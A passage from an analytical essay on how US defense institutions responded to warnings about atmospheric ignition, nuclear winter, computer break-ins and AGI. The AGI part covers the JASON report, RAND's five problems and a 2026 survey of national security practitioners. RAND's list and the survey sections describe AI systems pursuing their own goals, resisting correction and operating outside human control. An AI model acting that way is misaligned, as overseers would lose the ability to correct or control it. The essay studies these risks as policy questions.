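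That would be a thin margin if any bomb could heat enough air to such a temperature. The heated ball of air would have to be about 57 meters in radius, because particles from the reactions would escape a smaller ball before heating it. By the physicists' figures, this would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tons of bomb material, whereas the bomb in the 1945 test fissioned about a kilogram. In so large a ball, escaping light would also hit hot electrons and carry off still more energy, an effect called Compton scattering. The report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes that the losses "always overcompensate the gains".

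Konopinski and his colleagues still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. They added that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred meters might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination.

Bethe also gave the public a simpler argument in an old article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put online in 2020. He said that nuclear reactions in the material around a bomb would be less frequent than those inside stars. In the sun, even the reaction between protons and carbon would take several million years to use up the carbon.

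### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck wrote that Compton would let the project continue only if the calculated chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and that it was. She also quoted him as saying it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. People still use the figure, including as a threshold in a 2026 survey about AI.

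It is doubtful that anyone calculated such a probability. The story appeared 17 years after the conversation. LA-602 gives only a safety factor, which can't be converted into odds of disaster without an estimate of how likely the calculation is to be wrong. Retellings also disagree about the number. Horgan gives one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere.

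But Bethe also said that Compton never saw his calculations or Konopinski's better ones, so Compton may honestly have remembered a small remaining risk. Bethe's own statements became more definite over the years. Soon after the war, according to Time, he told a Senate committee only that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

If Compton did apply the threshold, it was less strict than it sounds. A three-in-a-million chance of killing all 2.3 billion people then alive amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later.

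The insiders could settle whether an atomic bomb would ignite the air because the man who raised the question was working with some of the few people able to answer it, and they needed the same physics to build the bomb. They did not have to persuade military officers to take the question seriously. Their answer deserves some suspicion, since it let them continue their own project and they reached it in secret, with no outside check. Physicists from the same laboratory later made a serious mistake about a nuclear reaction in the 1954 Castle Bravo test, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute little. But that error was a factor of 2.5, and the 1945 bomb was too small to ignite the air by a factor of roughly a million.

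### The smoke from burning cities

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would start enormous fires whose smoke might block the sun. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published estimates of the effect in *Science*. People call their paper TTAPS, after their initials, and the effect "nuclear winter".

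In a nuclear winter, explosions set fire to cities and forests, and the heat carries soot high into the air. The soot absorbs sunlight, so the ground below gets dark and cold. Rain normally washes smoke out within days or weeks, but soot that rises above the rain clouds can stay up much longer. Explosions at ground level also throw up fine dust, some of which reaches the stratosphere.

In many of the TTAPS simulations of explosions totaling several thousand megatons, average light fell to a few percent of normal and temperatures on land fell to between −15 and −25°C. The most surprising result was that about 100 megatons might be enough to cause major effects if the bombs fell on cities. The smoke's optical depth, a measure of how opaque it is, would average more than 2 across the hemisphere for weeks. A depth of 2 lets through about 14 percent of direct sunlight.

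In 1983 the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon agency that studied the effects of nuclear weapons, agreed to pay for a National Academy of Sciences study of nuclear winter. That August, an internal study at Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, found that a war with more than 6,000 detonations could cause mass fires and cooling, according to an account reprinted by Portside. The Academy's study, published in December 1984, found a "clear possibility" of severe effects over much of the northern temperate zone, along with very large uncertainties.

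### The Pentagon's answer

Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to review the science of nuclear winter and evaluate what it meant for strategy, targeting, arms control and civil defense. Weinberger (1985) replied in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*. He accepted the basic mechanism but had very little confidence that anyone could predict how cold it would get, or for how long.

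Several of his scientific objections were good. The one-dimensional TTAPS model represented height but not latitude or longitude, so it had no oceans, whose stored heat would keep nearby land warmer, as Turco and his colleagues had acknowledged. It also spread the smoke evenly over the whole hemisphere at the start, which made temperatures fall too fast. The amount of smoke was the weakest number. In a study for the Pentagon, two researchers examined 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities and found that wildfires there would produce 30 times less smoke in July than TTAPS had assumed, and almost 300 times less in January.

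The errors ran in both directions. Weinberger reported that in early three-dimensional models, rain removed much of the smoke, but sunlight heated and lifted the rest, so it might last longer. He quoted a Defense Science Board task force that could not rule out either extreme, months of freezing or no lasting effect.

He concluded from this uncertainty that existing policy was "fundamentally sound". In his view, the best way to avoid a nuclear winter was to deter nuclear war, and new weapons would help by being more accurate and less powerful. He also recommended the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which Reagan had announced nine months before TTAPS appeared. Even a single layer of missile defense, he suggested, might reduce the effects on the atmosphere more than any arms cuts the Soviet Union was likely to accept soon.

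Weinberger treated the scientific uncertainty inconsistently. He thought the science was too immature to justify new measures, such as exploding weapons closer to the ground to start fewer fires. Yet he wrote that the possibility of climatic effects "adds urgency to the implementation of these programs", by which he meant the modernization he already wanted. In the preface he recalled earlier scares about the global effects of nuclear weapons and said the basic policy would have remained sound even if those effects had been very severe, which suggests that scientific results were unlikely to change his mind.

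His case for missile defense was also weak if TTAPS was right about cities. Suppose an enemy launched 5,000 megatons and the defense stopped 90 percent. The remaining 500 megatons would still be five times the 100 megatons that TTAPS described as dangerous. The defense would have to stop 98 percent to get down to that level, and it still wouldn't reduce the smoke from American weapons exploding in the Soviet Union.

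His general point about deterrence was better. A full nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people even if the climate didn't change, so governments already had an overwhelming reason to prevent one. But nuclear winter would affect how many weapons a country could safely use, where it should aim them, and whether survivors would have food. In the summer of 1985 a consulting firm told the Defense Nuclear Agency that evacuating cities "would not necessarily enhance long-term prospects for survival", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. Weinberger had reported that civil defense planners thought it impractical to change anything until they knew more.

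Sagan told two House subcommittees that the Pentagon had used the science to justify its policies instead of reappraising them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*, he said he would have given the report a D, or perhaps a C minus, in his graduate seminar.

Judging by funding, SDI was fairly clearly a higher priority than research on nuclear winter. The Defense Department planned to spend $1.5 million on the climatic effects of nuclear war in fiscal 1985, and the Department of Energy about $2 million a year. SDI received about $1.4 billion in 1985, although physicists were at least as uncertain about whether it would work as they were about nuclear winter.

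### Forty years of modeling

Better models soon weakened the original nuclear winter forecast. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider predicted a milder cooling, which they compared to autumn. In 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells, and Carl Sagan warned that the smoke might damage harvests in Asia. Most of the smoke stayed too low to travel far, which embarrassed him, though scattered oil fires are a poor test of how smoke from a burning city would behave.

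Interest in nuclear winter faded after the Cold War, but the theory survived. Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* describes a 2019 study by Joshua Coupe and colleagues as a replay of TTAPS with modern climate models. They assumed that a war between the United States and Russia would put 150 million tons of soot into the upper atmosphere, and found that summer temperatures would fall below freezing across much of the Northern Hemisphere. Satellite data have also shown smoke from Canadian forest fires absorbing sunlight and rising through the stratosphere, as the theory requires.

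Much of the argument is now about how much soot would get that high. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos modeled a war between India and Pakistan with 100 small weapons and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Critics replied that the modeled target contained too little to burn. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as still divided.

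Congress asked for a new assessment in 2021. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) considers four scenarios, from a single explosion to a large exchange, and follows the effects from the fuel on the ground to the climate and food supply. The committee found major uncertainties at every stage. It recommended that government agencies have several research groups run their models on the same cases to show where the models disagree and why. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee also wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. That should improve the science, but the extreme cases may account for most of the expected deaths.

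Defense institutions studied the warning and funded some research. Yet 43 years after TTAPS, no public American rule about the arsenal's size or targets appears to be based on nuclear winter. A 2024 report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, summarized by defensehub in *Reevaluating the Unthinkable*, accuses the national security community of neglecting the risk. The theory may have had more influence in Moscow. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, said years later that it had encouraged him to seek arms cuts, although Weinberger had dismissed Soviet interest in the subject as propaganda.

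### Willis Ware and the shared computer

The warning about computers began inside the defense establishment. In the 1960s the armed forces began buying computers that many people could use at once from distant terminals. Willis Ware, an engineer at RAND, also sat on the scientific advisory board of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. According to Kaplan (2016), the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and Ware was among the first to conclude that those countries could someday do the same to the United States.

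In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, presented at a conference in April 1967, Ware (1967) told computer specialists that attempts to penetrate military computers "must be anticipated". He went through a typical system part by part, without trying to prove that anyone had made such an attempt. An eavesdropper might tap the lines or pick up radiation from the circuits. An operator could replace a protective program with a rigged one, and a programmer working with an engineer could hide a "bug" that nobody would notice for a long time. A clever user might study the software and open a way into other people's files.

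That June a Pentagon official asked for a study, and by October the Defense Science Board had a task force, with Ware as chairman. Its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, in which every user had a clearance and every terminal and line was physically protected. That technology could not protect an open system, which had uncleared users and unprotected lines, and the report advised against putting secrets in one.

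Security directives at the time prohibited the operation of shared computer systems. The task force first asked the department to relax that ban so that people could gain experience with these systems. It also asked for interim standards, an organization to certify systems as secure, and more research.

Few people could read this advice, because the report stayed classified for nine years. According to a notice at the front, everything in the report was available in a well-stocked technical library, but it was classified Confidential because readers might take it for official policy. Ware (2000), in *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, later credited the report with starting computer security in the Defense Department.

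Meanwhile the department was building the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. *Cybersecurity governance* (2017) argues that the early internet's lack of security was a deliberate compromise, because the department separated network research from network security and restricted the security work to military networks. This let the research network grow quickly but left other people to deal with the risk later.

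### Reagan goes to the movies

In *WarGames*, a teenager with a home computer breaks into American missile command and almost starts a nuclear war. Reagan watched it at Camp David in June 1983, the weekend it came out. A few days later, according to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan*, he described the plot to a room of officials and members of Congress and asked, "Could something like this really happen?" General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think", according to /Film's *Why Ronald Reagan Was Terrified Of A Beloved '80s Movie*.

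Fifteen months after that, on 17 September 1984, Reagan signed the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), a binding order that came 17 years after Ware's conference paper. The policy required agencies to secure every system that handled classified information, and to protect other sensitive systems in proportion to the threat. It made the Secretary of Defense responsible for carrying it out and gave the NSA's director authority to approve standards and equipment.

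The film probably deserves less credit than it usually gets. Reagan's directive replaced an earlier presidential directive on protecting telecommunications and required agencies to continue the work begun under it, so he was extending an existing policy. People at the Pentagon also already knew the answer to his question. But that knowledge had been available since 1970 without leading to such an order, and the President's curiosity made the matter urgent.

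The directive also addressed only part of the danger shown in *WarGames*. It was about "hostile exploitation" of computers by spies, terrorists and criminals, and did not mention machines that might do harm without an intruder. The main danger in the film is the computer that the military has put in control of its missiles, not the teenager. The computer cannot tell a game from a real war and keeps trying to launch the missiles.

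In October 1986 a White House steering group extended protection to sensitive but unclassified information across the federal government. Many in Congress objected to putting the NSA, a secret military agency, in charge of civilian computers. The Computer Security Act of 1987 gave most of that work to the civilian National Bureau of Standards, and in 1990 President George H. W. Bush signed a revised directive.

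### Eligible Receiver

Pentagon computers remained vulnerable despite an order to secure them. In June 1997, an NSA team attacked them in an exercise called Eligible Receiver. The team played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba, and used only ordinary equipment and tools publicly available on the internet. SC Magazine, citing Kaplan's book on the subject, reports that the team hacked into the National Military Command Center on the first day and that many systems had simple passwords or none.

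Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* explains that the exercise's attack on the power grids and emergency telephone lines of eight cities was a tabletop game, while the break-in at Pacific Command's computers was real. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) reports, based on declassified papers, that participants also staged a hijacking at sea and a hostage crisis. The team's chief targeting officer said it had done about 30 percent of what it could have. The defenders had trouble telling an attack from a crime, so they could not decide whether the military or the police should respond.

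In February 1998 real intruders entered military networks while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq. Officials suspected Iraq, but the culprits were teenagers in California and Israel. The Department of Defense noted in slides that the episode had confirmed the findings of Eligible Receiver. That December the Pentagon set up a joint task force to defend its networks, 18 months after the exercise and more than 31 years after Ware's paper. The task force eventually grew into United States Cyber Command.

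### Why the responses differed

| | Ignition of the air (1942) | Nuclear winter (1983) | Computer break-ins (1967) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could anyone calculate the hazard? | Yes, with a huge margin of safety | Only within a very wide range | No |
| What would acting on it have cost? | Possibly the bomb, had the answer been bad | Possibly many weapons and much of the targeting plan | Money, convenience and some agencies' independence |
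| Could anyone demonstrate it safely? | No | No, only partial comparisons such as forest fires | Yes, by breaking in |
| Time to binding action | None needed | None in 43 years | 17 years to a directive, 31 to a joint task force |

A calculation ended the worry that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, because even its worst assumptions left a large margin of safety. The calculations for nuclear winter ranged from mild to catastrophic, and Weinberger could use that range as a reason to wait. But uncertainty alone does not explain his decision, since Reagan signed an order on computer security even though Vessey gave him no probability that hackers would start a war. Officials seem to have required reliable estimates mainly when a warning threatened something they wanted to keep.

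How much a demonstration achieved depended on who saw it. In the early 1970s Air Force testers broke into several computers, including one designed to be secure, but their reports circulated mostly among specialists. The Eligible Receiver exercise embarrassed senior commanders by showing that their own networks were vulnerable. Nobody could demonstrate nuclear winter in this way, because the only full test would be a nuclear war.

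Warnings about computer security were also easier for a military to accept than warnings about nuclear winter. Shared computers endangered the side that built them mostly because an enemy might exploit them, so the warning was partly a claim about what that enemy could do. The armed forces know how to respond to such claims, by building defenses and creating a command. Nuclear winter could result from America's own weapons even if they all worked as intended. It was also hard to calculate, expensive to act on and impossible to demonstrate, so one cannot tell from its fate which of these obstacles mattered most.

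## What defense advisers and officials believe about AGI

Opinion about AGI among people who advise the Pentagon has changed much faster than opinion about nuclear winter did. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) reported that the "existential threats" of AI seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American national security practitioners, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent. Different people were answering different questions, so comparing the two documents probably exaggerates how many people have changed their minds.

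### What JASON told the Pentagon

The office that requested the JASON study, under the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, wanted AGI. In its statement of work, it complained that existing robots coped badly with "unstructured, open-world, uncertain environments" and concluded that "we must develop the science base" for general machine intelligence. It asked JASON whether researchers had made the necessary breakthroughs in acquiring knowledge, whether machines could reason and plan in large and partly unknown settings, and whether anyone understood human social thinking well enough to build machines that people would trust. In the last question, the office cited a January 2015 open letter in which many scientists warned about the pitfalls of AI, and asked whether people could verify that such machines would do what they wanted.

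JASON answered no to the questions about knowledge and trust. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, worked in some partly known settings, such as city streets, but JASON did not consider this a step toward general intelligence. JASON treated the open letter's warning about humanity's future as a question about testing, which the Pentagon could fund. It replied that methods for verifying AI were immature and that the Pentagon could help improve them.

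Seventeen people briefed the group over three days in June and July 2016. Most were academics or government research managers, and only Peter Norvig of Google came from a company. One of the last speakers was Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a leading AI researcher who had signed the open letter and was already warning that very capable machines with badly chosen goals could be dangerous. The passage on existential threats names only the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk as people who held such fears, and leaves out Russell.

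JASON gave several reasons for setting the fears aside. The fears came from predictions about AGI, a small research area that had produced little so far, and had little to do with the parts of AI that were advancing quickly. People had once expected chess and Go to require something like human thought, but computers had beaten the best players with fast search and, in Go, neural networks. The word "autonomy" also caused confusion, because it could mean free will or just the ability to follow complicated rules without help. Military drones had some of the second kind and, in JASON's view, were "not even a small step" toward the first. JASON also quoted a Stanford panel of AI researchers, which had found no cause for concern that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind".

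The Stanford panel looked only as far as 2030, so its finding is little evidence of what might happen later. The statement about "most computer scientists" also needed evidence. In a survey from the same year by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Most of those researchers were optimistic overall, but they evidently did not dismiss the danger.

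### How the forecast has held up

JASON recommended that the Pentagon spend a "modest" amount on AGI research, because AGI was "not currently a rapidly advancing area of AI". It thought that using AI to assist people was much more promising. This was reasonable advice about spending. Many of the people who called their work AGI research in 2016 were designing "cognitive architectures", blueprints for a whole artificial mind, which did not lead to today's most capable systems.

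JASON's advice rested on the mistaken forecast that the technologies driving the AI boom "may impact AGI only modestly". By late 2026 deep networks could write software, answer questions on nearly any academic subject and work through long tasks with little supervision. People still disagree about whether these networks are AGI, but they are much more general than anything JASON expected.

Part of the mistake came from treating AGI as a group of researchers as well as a goal. If AGI is a small specialty within computer science, progress in deep learning, a much larger one, doesn't count as progress toward AGI. JASON noticed a related problem, that the boundary between AI and AGI "keeps being shifted by AI successes", but used this to argue that AGI mattered little to the military.

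JASON also came close to predicting later progress in AI. Its report shows a picture of a street musician playing an accordion and says that no machine could yet discuss whether a passerby would put money in the musician's tip bag. JASON added that deep learning might be able to do so with a large enough data set on human activities, and ordinary chatbots can now discuss such a picture easily. JASON was also right that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying to raise a score, was advancing quickly, and that much of the leading research would be possible only for large organizations. It was too optimistic about self-driving cars, which it said were limited "less by technology than by policy".

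### A sound warning about reliability

JASON's chapter on the weaknesses of deep learning has held up better. It found deep learning weak in the "ilities", meaning reliability, maintainability, verifiability and similar qualities that engineers expect of a finished product. A network learns millions or billions of numbers from its training data, and nobody can predict from them how it will respond to every input. Two networks trained differently for the same job may agree on ordinary cases but disagree on rare ones.

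The report's best example is a photograph of a panda, which a neural network identified correctly with 57.7 percent confidence. Researchers then added a faint pattern calculated to push the network toward a different answer. The picture looked the same to a person, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

A simplified network shows how such a small change can have a large effect. Suppose the network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Shifting every input by a small amount *ε*, in whichever direction raises the total, raises it by *ε* times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A color picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million inputs. With *ε* at 0.007, these small changes together have the same effect as changing a single typical input by 21,000.

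JASON thought errors like this might be acceptable in some commercial products but probably not in weapons. It recommended that the Pentagon help make AI a real engineering discipline, and suggested surrounding neural networks with other software that could supervise them. This was good advice, and it also supports part of the worry that JASON had played down. Without a way to tell how a network will behave in an unfamiliar situation, nobody can promise that a much more capable one will stay within its limits.

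### Studies that left AGI out

Other defense studies of the period mostly said little about AGI. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) noted that there was "no need to solve the long-term AI problem of general intelligence" to build valuable systems for specific purposes. Its table of future capabilities listed "general purpose, idea-based reasoning", judgment and intuition as possible in the long term. The board wanted the Pentagon to adopt existing technology faster, so it was sensible to limit the subject this way.

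The Defense Science Board mentioned "potential perils", but the Federation of American Scientists pointed out in *Autonomous Military Technology at a “Tipping Point”* that the board had not considered catastrophic failures in any depth. The board did ask for systems that let people tell when a machine was working outside its competence and act on it. That is a modest version of what people who fear loss of control want, although the board was thinking of individual vehicles and programs.

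MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research center that works mainly for the Defense Department, explicitly excluded AGI from the scope of a September 2019 slide presentation. *AI Study* (Martinez, 2019) states, "We will address: Narrow AI not General AI", and defines narrow AI by tasks that assist human intelligence, such as perceiving and classifying. Just before that definition, Martinez quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. People worried about AGI often quote the same passage, but Martinez used it to introduce the need for "robust AI", which included testing, security and explanations that users could follow.

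*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* (2017), by HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, has a section on general AI and superintelligence. Judging by the table of contents, the section is about a page long.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, had more scope to consider AGI because its legal definition of AI included systems "designed to think or act like a human". *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, lists "more general artificial intelligence" as one of five research frontiers and says that AI so far had "narrow and deep competencies", fundamentally different from human abilities. The chapter also says that AI is difficult to forecast, and that five years earlier few people would have predicted programs whose writing was almost indistinguishable from a person's.

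The commission was more confident when it argued for action. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) says that the AI revolution "is not a strategic surprise" and that people could anticipate how research would turn into applications. The commission's main concern was that China might overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and it warned that facing an AI-equipped enemy without using AI was "an invitation to disaster". It also wanted careful testing and worried that badly designed weapons could escalate a conflict.

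The panels behind these studies had practical reasons to leave out AGI, since debating machines that may be decades away does little to help a panel recommend purchases for the next few years. But leaving it out also let them avoid saying how likely AGI was or what evidence would change their minds. When language models improved suddenly in the early 2020s, the Pentagon had several good studies of narrow AI and almost no public analysis of anything broader.

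### How the arguments got in

Some of the people who brought AGI risk into national security had first studied catastrophic risks. The clearest case is Jason Matheny, who published a 2007 paper on reducing the risk of human extinction and worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied such dangers. He then directed IARPA, founded a center on security and emerging technology at Georgetown University, served on the NSCAI and worked in the Biden White House. In 2022 he became president of RAND.

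Jeff Alstott, who had worked at IARPA and the White House, also joined RAND. Open Philanthropy, a foundation long concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on emerging technology.

This only partly explains why RAND took up the subject. Matheny was also on the NSCAI, whose 2021 report gave AGI little attention, so one sympathetic insider was not enough. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few months after he arrived at RAND, and millions of people could then see that a single program could do many unrelated tasks. Both the people and the evidence had changed, so it is hard to separate their effects.

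By 2025 established scholars of war were also writing about AGI. Contributors to the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) included Miles Brundage, a former senior adviser at OpenAI, and James Fearon, who is best known for explaining why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. Its editors included Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who had worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons.

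### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre, a former Pentagon strategist, and Joel Predd set out RAND's main argument in February 2025. Mitre then presented it to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked the senators what the government would do if an AI company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. The testimony, Mitre noted, drew on the February paper, which identified these problems:

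- **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not retaliate.
- **Systemic shifts in power.** Countries that used AGI well in their economies and armed forces might gradually overtake the others, even if it never produced a decisive weapon.
- **Weapons of mass destruction for nonexperts.** AGI might guide people with little training through work that now takes specialists.
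- **Artificial entities with agency.** AI systems might pursue goals of their own and resist correction, or people might depend on systems they no longer understood well enough to control.
- **Instability.** Countries might race for AGI, misjudge one another and start a war, even if nobody ever built it.

Loss of control is the only item in this list that is plainly a claim about a hazard. Wonder weapons, shifts in power and weapons for nonexperts are mainly claims about capability, which defense officials are used to hearing. The warning about instability resembles Mark Gubrud's 1997 argument that the arms race itself could be disastrous. An official who thinks machines with their own goals are science fiction may still read the paper because of the cyberattack it describes.

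One drawback of the combination is that a senator who remembers mostly the wonder weapon may conclude that the United States should build it first. The Washington Times (2025), for example, opened its report of the hearing with RAND's warning about sudden "wonder weapons" in cyberspace. In a later talk, Mitre stressed that progress on one of these problems could make another worse, according to *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary by NSI, a research company that works for the Pentagon. A country that cuts testing to stay ahead of a rival, for instance, increases the chance of losing control of its own system, and one that releases its models freely to keep anyone from having too much power may help a terrorist.

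RAND did not claim to know whether or when AGI would arrive. Harvard Law School's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), an announcement for a RAND talk, calls AGI "plausible" and its pace and progress very uncertain. RAND was similarly cautious about molecular manufacturing in 1995, when it recommended a feasibility study. With AGI, it has asked what officials would do if the forecast came true. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of "Day After" exercises in which participants play the president's most senior security advisers. A simulated National Security Advisor leads them through a crisis that may also be a sign of greater changes to come, and they have to recommend a response. The exercises let people practice making decisions about AGI without having to agree on when it will arrive.

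### The 2026 survey

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed national security practitioners about AGI for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. They recruited people through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. IST sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey, 16 of them in interviews. The survey took 30 to 50 minutes, and participants received $150 each.

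Eighty-seven percent of the respondents were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. They included retired generals, former assistant secretaries and intelligence officials. But only 47 percent of those with government experience, about 45 people, had worked in the Defense Department, so the survey is better evidence about the wider national security community than about the armed forces.

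The survey defined "AGI-like" systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median best guess for their arrival was 2032, and 80 percent of respondents expected them by 2035. In 2005, Ray Kurzweil had predicted a date of about 2030. The median date for systems that significantly surpass people in every domain was 2038, although twenty respondents said this would never happen.

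Respondents disagreed much more about loss of control. The median probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or higher. But the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, and they clustered toward the two ends. Few respondents were near the median, so it would be misleading to say that national security experts see a one-in-three chance. Respondents also split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI, with 39 percent confident and 39 percent skeptical.

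Respondents may have disagreed partly because they read the question differently. AI "outside human control" could mean a single program that escapes from a test or a world in which people can no longer correct AI at all. Other answers suggest that many respondents had something less than a global disaster in mind. Only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of human extinction from AI in the next 50 years below 1 percent.

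The survey then asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Thirty-five percent of respondents chose a limit below 1 percent, 12 percent would accept 20 percent or more, and 24 percent were too uncertain to choose. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compared each person's limit with their own estimate of the risk and found that 61 percent put the risk at or above their limit.

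The 61 percent figure is based on only the 56 of 111 respondents who gave usable answers to both questions. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine put it in the same range, and 22 put it lower. The figure combines the first two groups, or about 34 people, but fewer than half of the 56 thought the risk was clearly too high. The survey's text is imprecise in places, such as the statement that "most" believe the risk already exceeds their own threshold.

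Respondents ranked misuse by adversaries above loss of control as a threat to the United States, with 72 percent placing misuse in their top three. Automated disinformation was in the top three for 51 percent, while the gradual surrender of human decisions to AI tied with security flaws in AI systems at 39 percent. Their top concern about warfare was that AI would speed up military decisions beyond what human commanders could handle. Ninety-six percent wanted people to make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

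Respondents also doubted that anyone would act on a warning. Several wrote that the government had no process for deciding how to respond to a sign of danger, although Congress had recently ordered the Pentagon to form an AI Futures Steering Committee. One thought colleagues were still "fighting the war of 2023".

### Who paid and who answered

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) supported the survey and partnered with IST on it. FLI campaigns against dangerous AI and organized the 2015 open letter that JASON's sponsor had asked about. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. FLI therefore has an interest in showing that security officials are worried.

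FLI's funding matters most for the choice of questions. For example, the comparison between estimated and acceptable risk draws on what FLI's president, Max Tegmark, calls the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton. The survey's foreword repeats the doubtful story of Compton's odds on igniting the atmosphere. But FLI doesn't appear to have dictated the results. Respondents ranked misuse well above loss of control, most thought extinction very unlikely, and the report includes objections from people who reject the whole idea of AGI.

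The sample is a bigger problem. More than 93 percent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important issue. The 239 people who did not complete the survey might have answered very differently. If none of them expected AGI by 2035, the share among everyone invited would be about 25 percent instead of 80 percent, and if all of them did, it would be 94 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey data can't narrow the range.

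The exact dates also deserve some caution. The survey asked each person for the years by which AGI had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of arriving, and nineteen people gave years out of order. The analysts corrected two answers that were exactly reversed and kept only the middle date from the other seventeen. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the group's dates are close to those of professional forecasters. Both groups may be right, or the respondents may have read the forecasts.

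Survey respondents leaned slightly toward safety over speed, but the Pentagon's leaders may not share that caution. The department's AI strategy of January 2026, which the survey report quotes, says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The survey of 111 people who work on AI cannot show how many officials agree with that statement.

### Andrew Marshall in the foreword

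Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote the foreword with IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner. They say Andrew Marshall of the Office of Net Assessment spent decades warning institutions not to misjudge their ability to adapt. Some respondents wanted the government to treat AI as a "strategic environment" instead of a tool to buy. Shanahan and Reiner think Marshall would have taken this as a demand to reorganize.

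This is a fair use of Marshall's ideas about organization. His public record gives less support for applying them to loss of control, since net assessment was a method for comparing rivals. Shanahan and Reiner bring the two together by suggesting that the United States seek a lasting advantage in testing AI, instead of simply racing to build more capable systems.

The paper goes too far when it treats the respondents as "the community closest to this technology" and infers from their disagreement that AI companies face more uncertainty than they admit. Most of the respondents were policy specialists. The companies may well be more uncertain than they say, but a survey of officials is weak evidence for this.

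### The skeptics

Some respondents thought the survey was asking about the wrong thing. One wrote that AGI and superintelligence were not "useful constructs to inform policy". Another argued that the military could improve its abilities without deciding how likely either was. The Defense Science Board made a similar point in 2016, and it is still true of many decisions. A logistics officer choosing a program to schedule repairs does not need a date for AGI. It is less true of decisions about how much to spend on containing AI agents, which depend heavily on what the agents will be able to do.

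Skeptics also distrusted the source of the forecasts. Several told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that AI companies had a financial interest in how people defined AGI and would use the idea to attract investment. Others said that the government could not test the companies' claims for itself. This objection is serious because officials who rely on a seller's account of a product can easily be fooled. It also applies to reassuring claims, and independent testing would help with both kinds.

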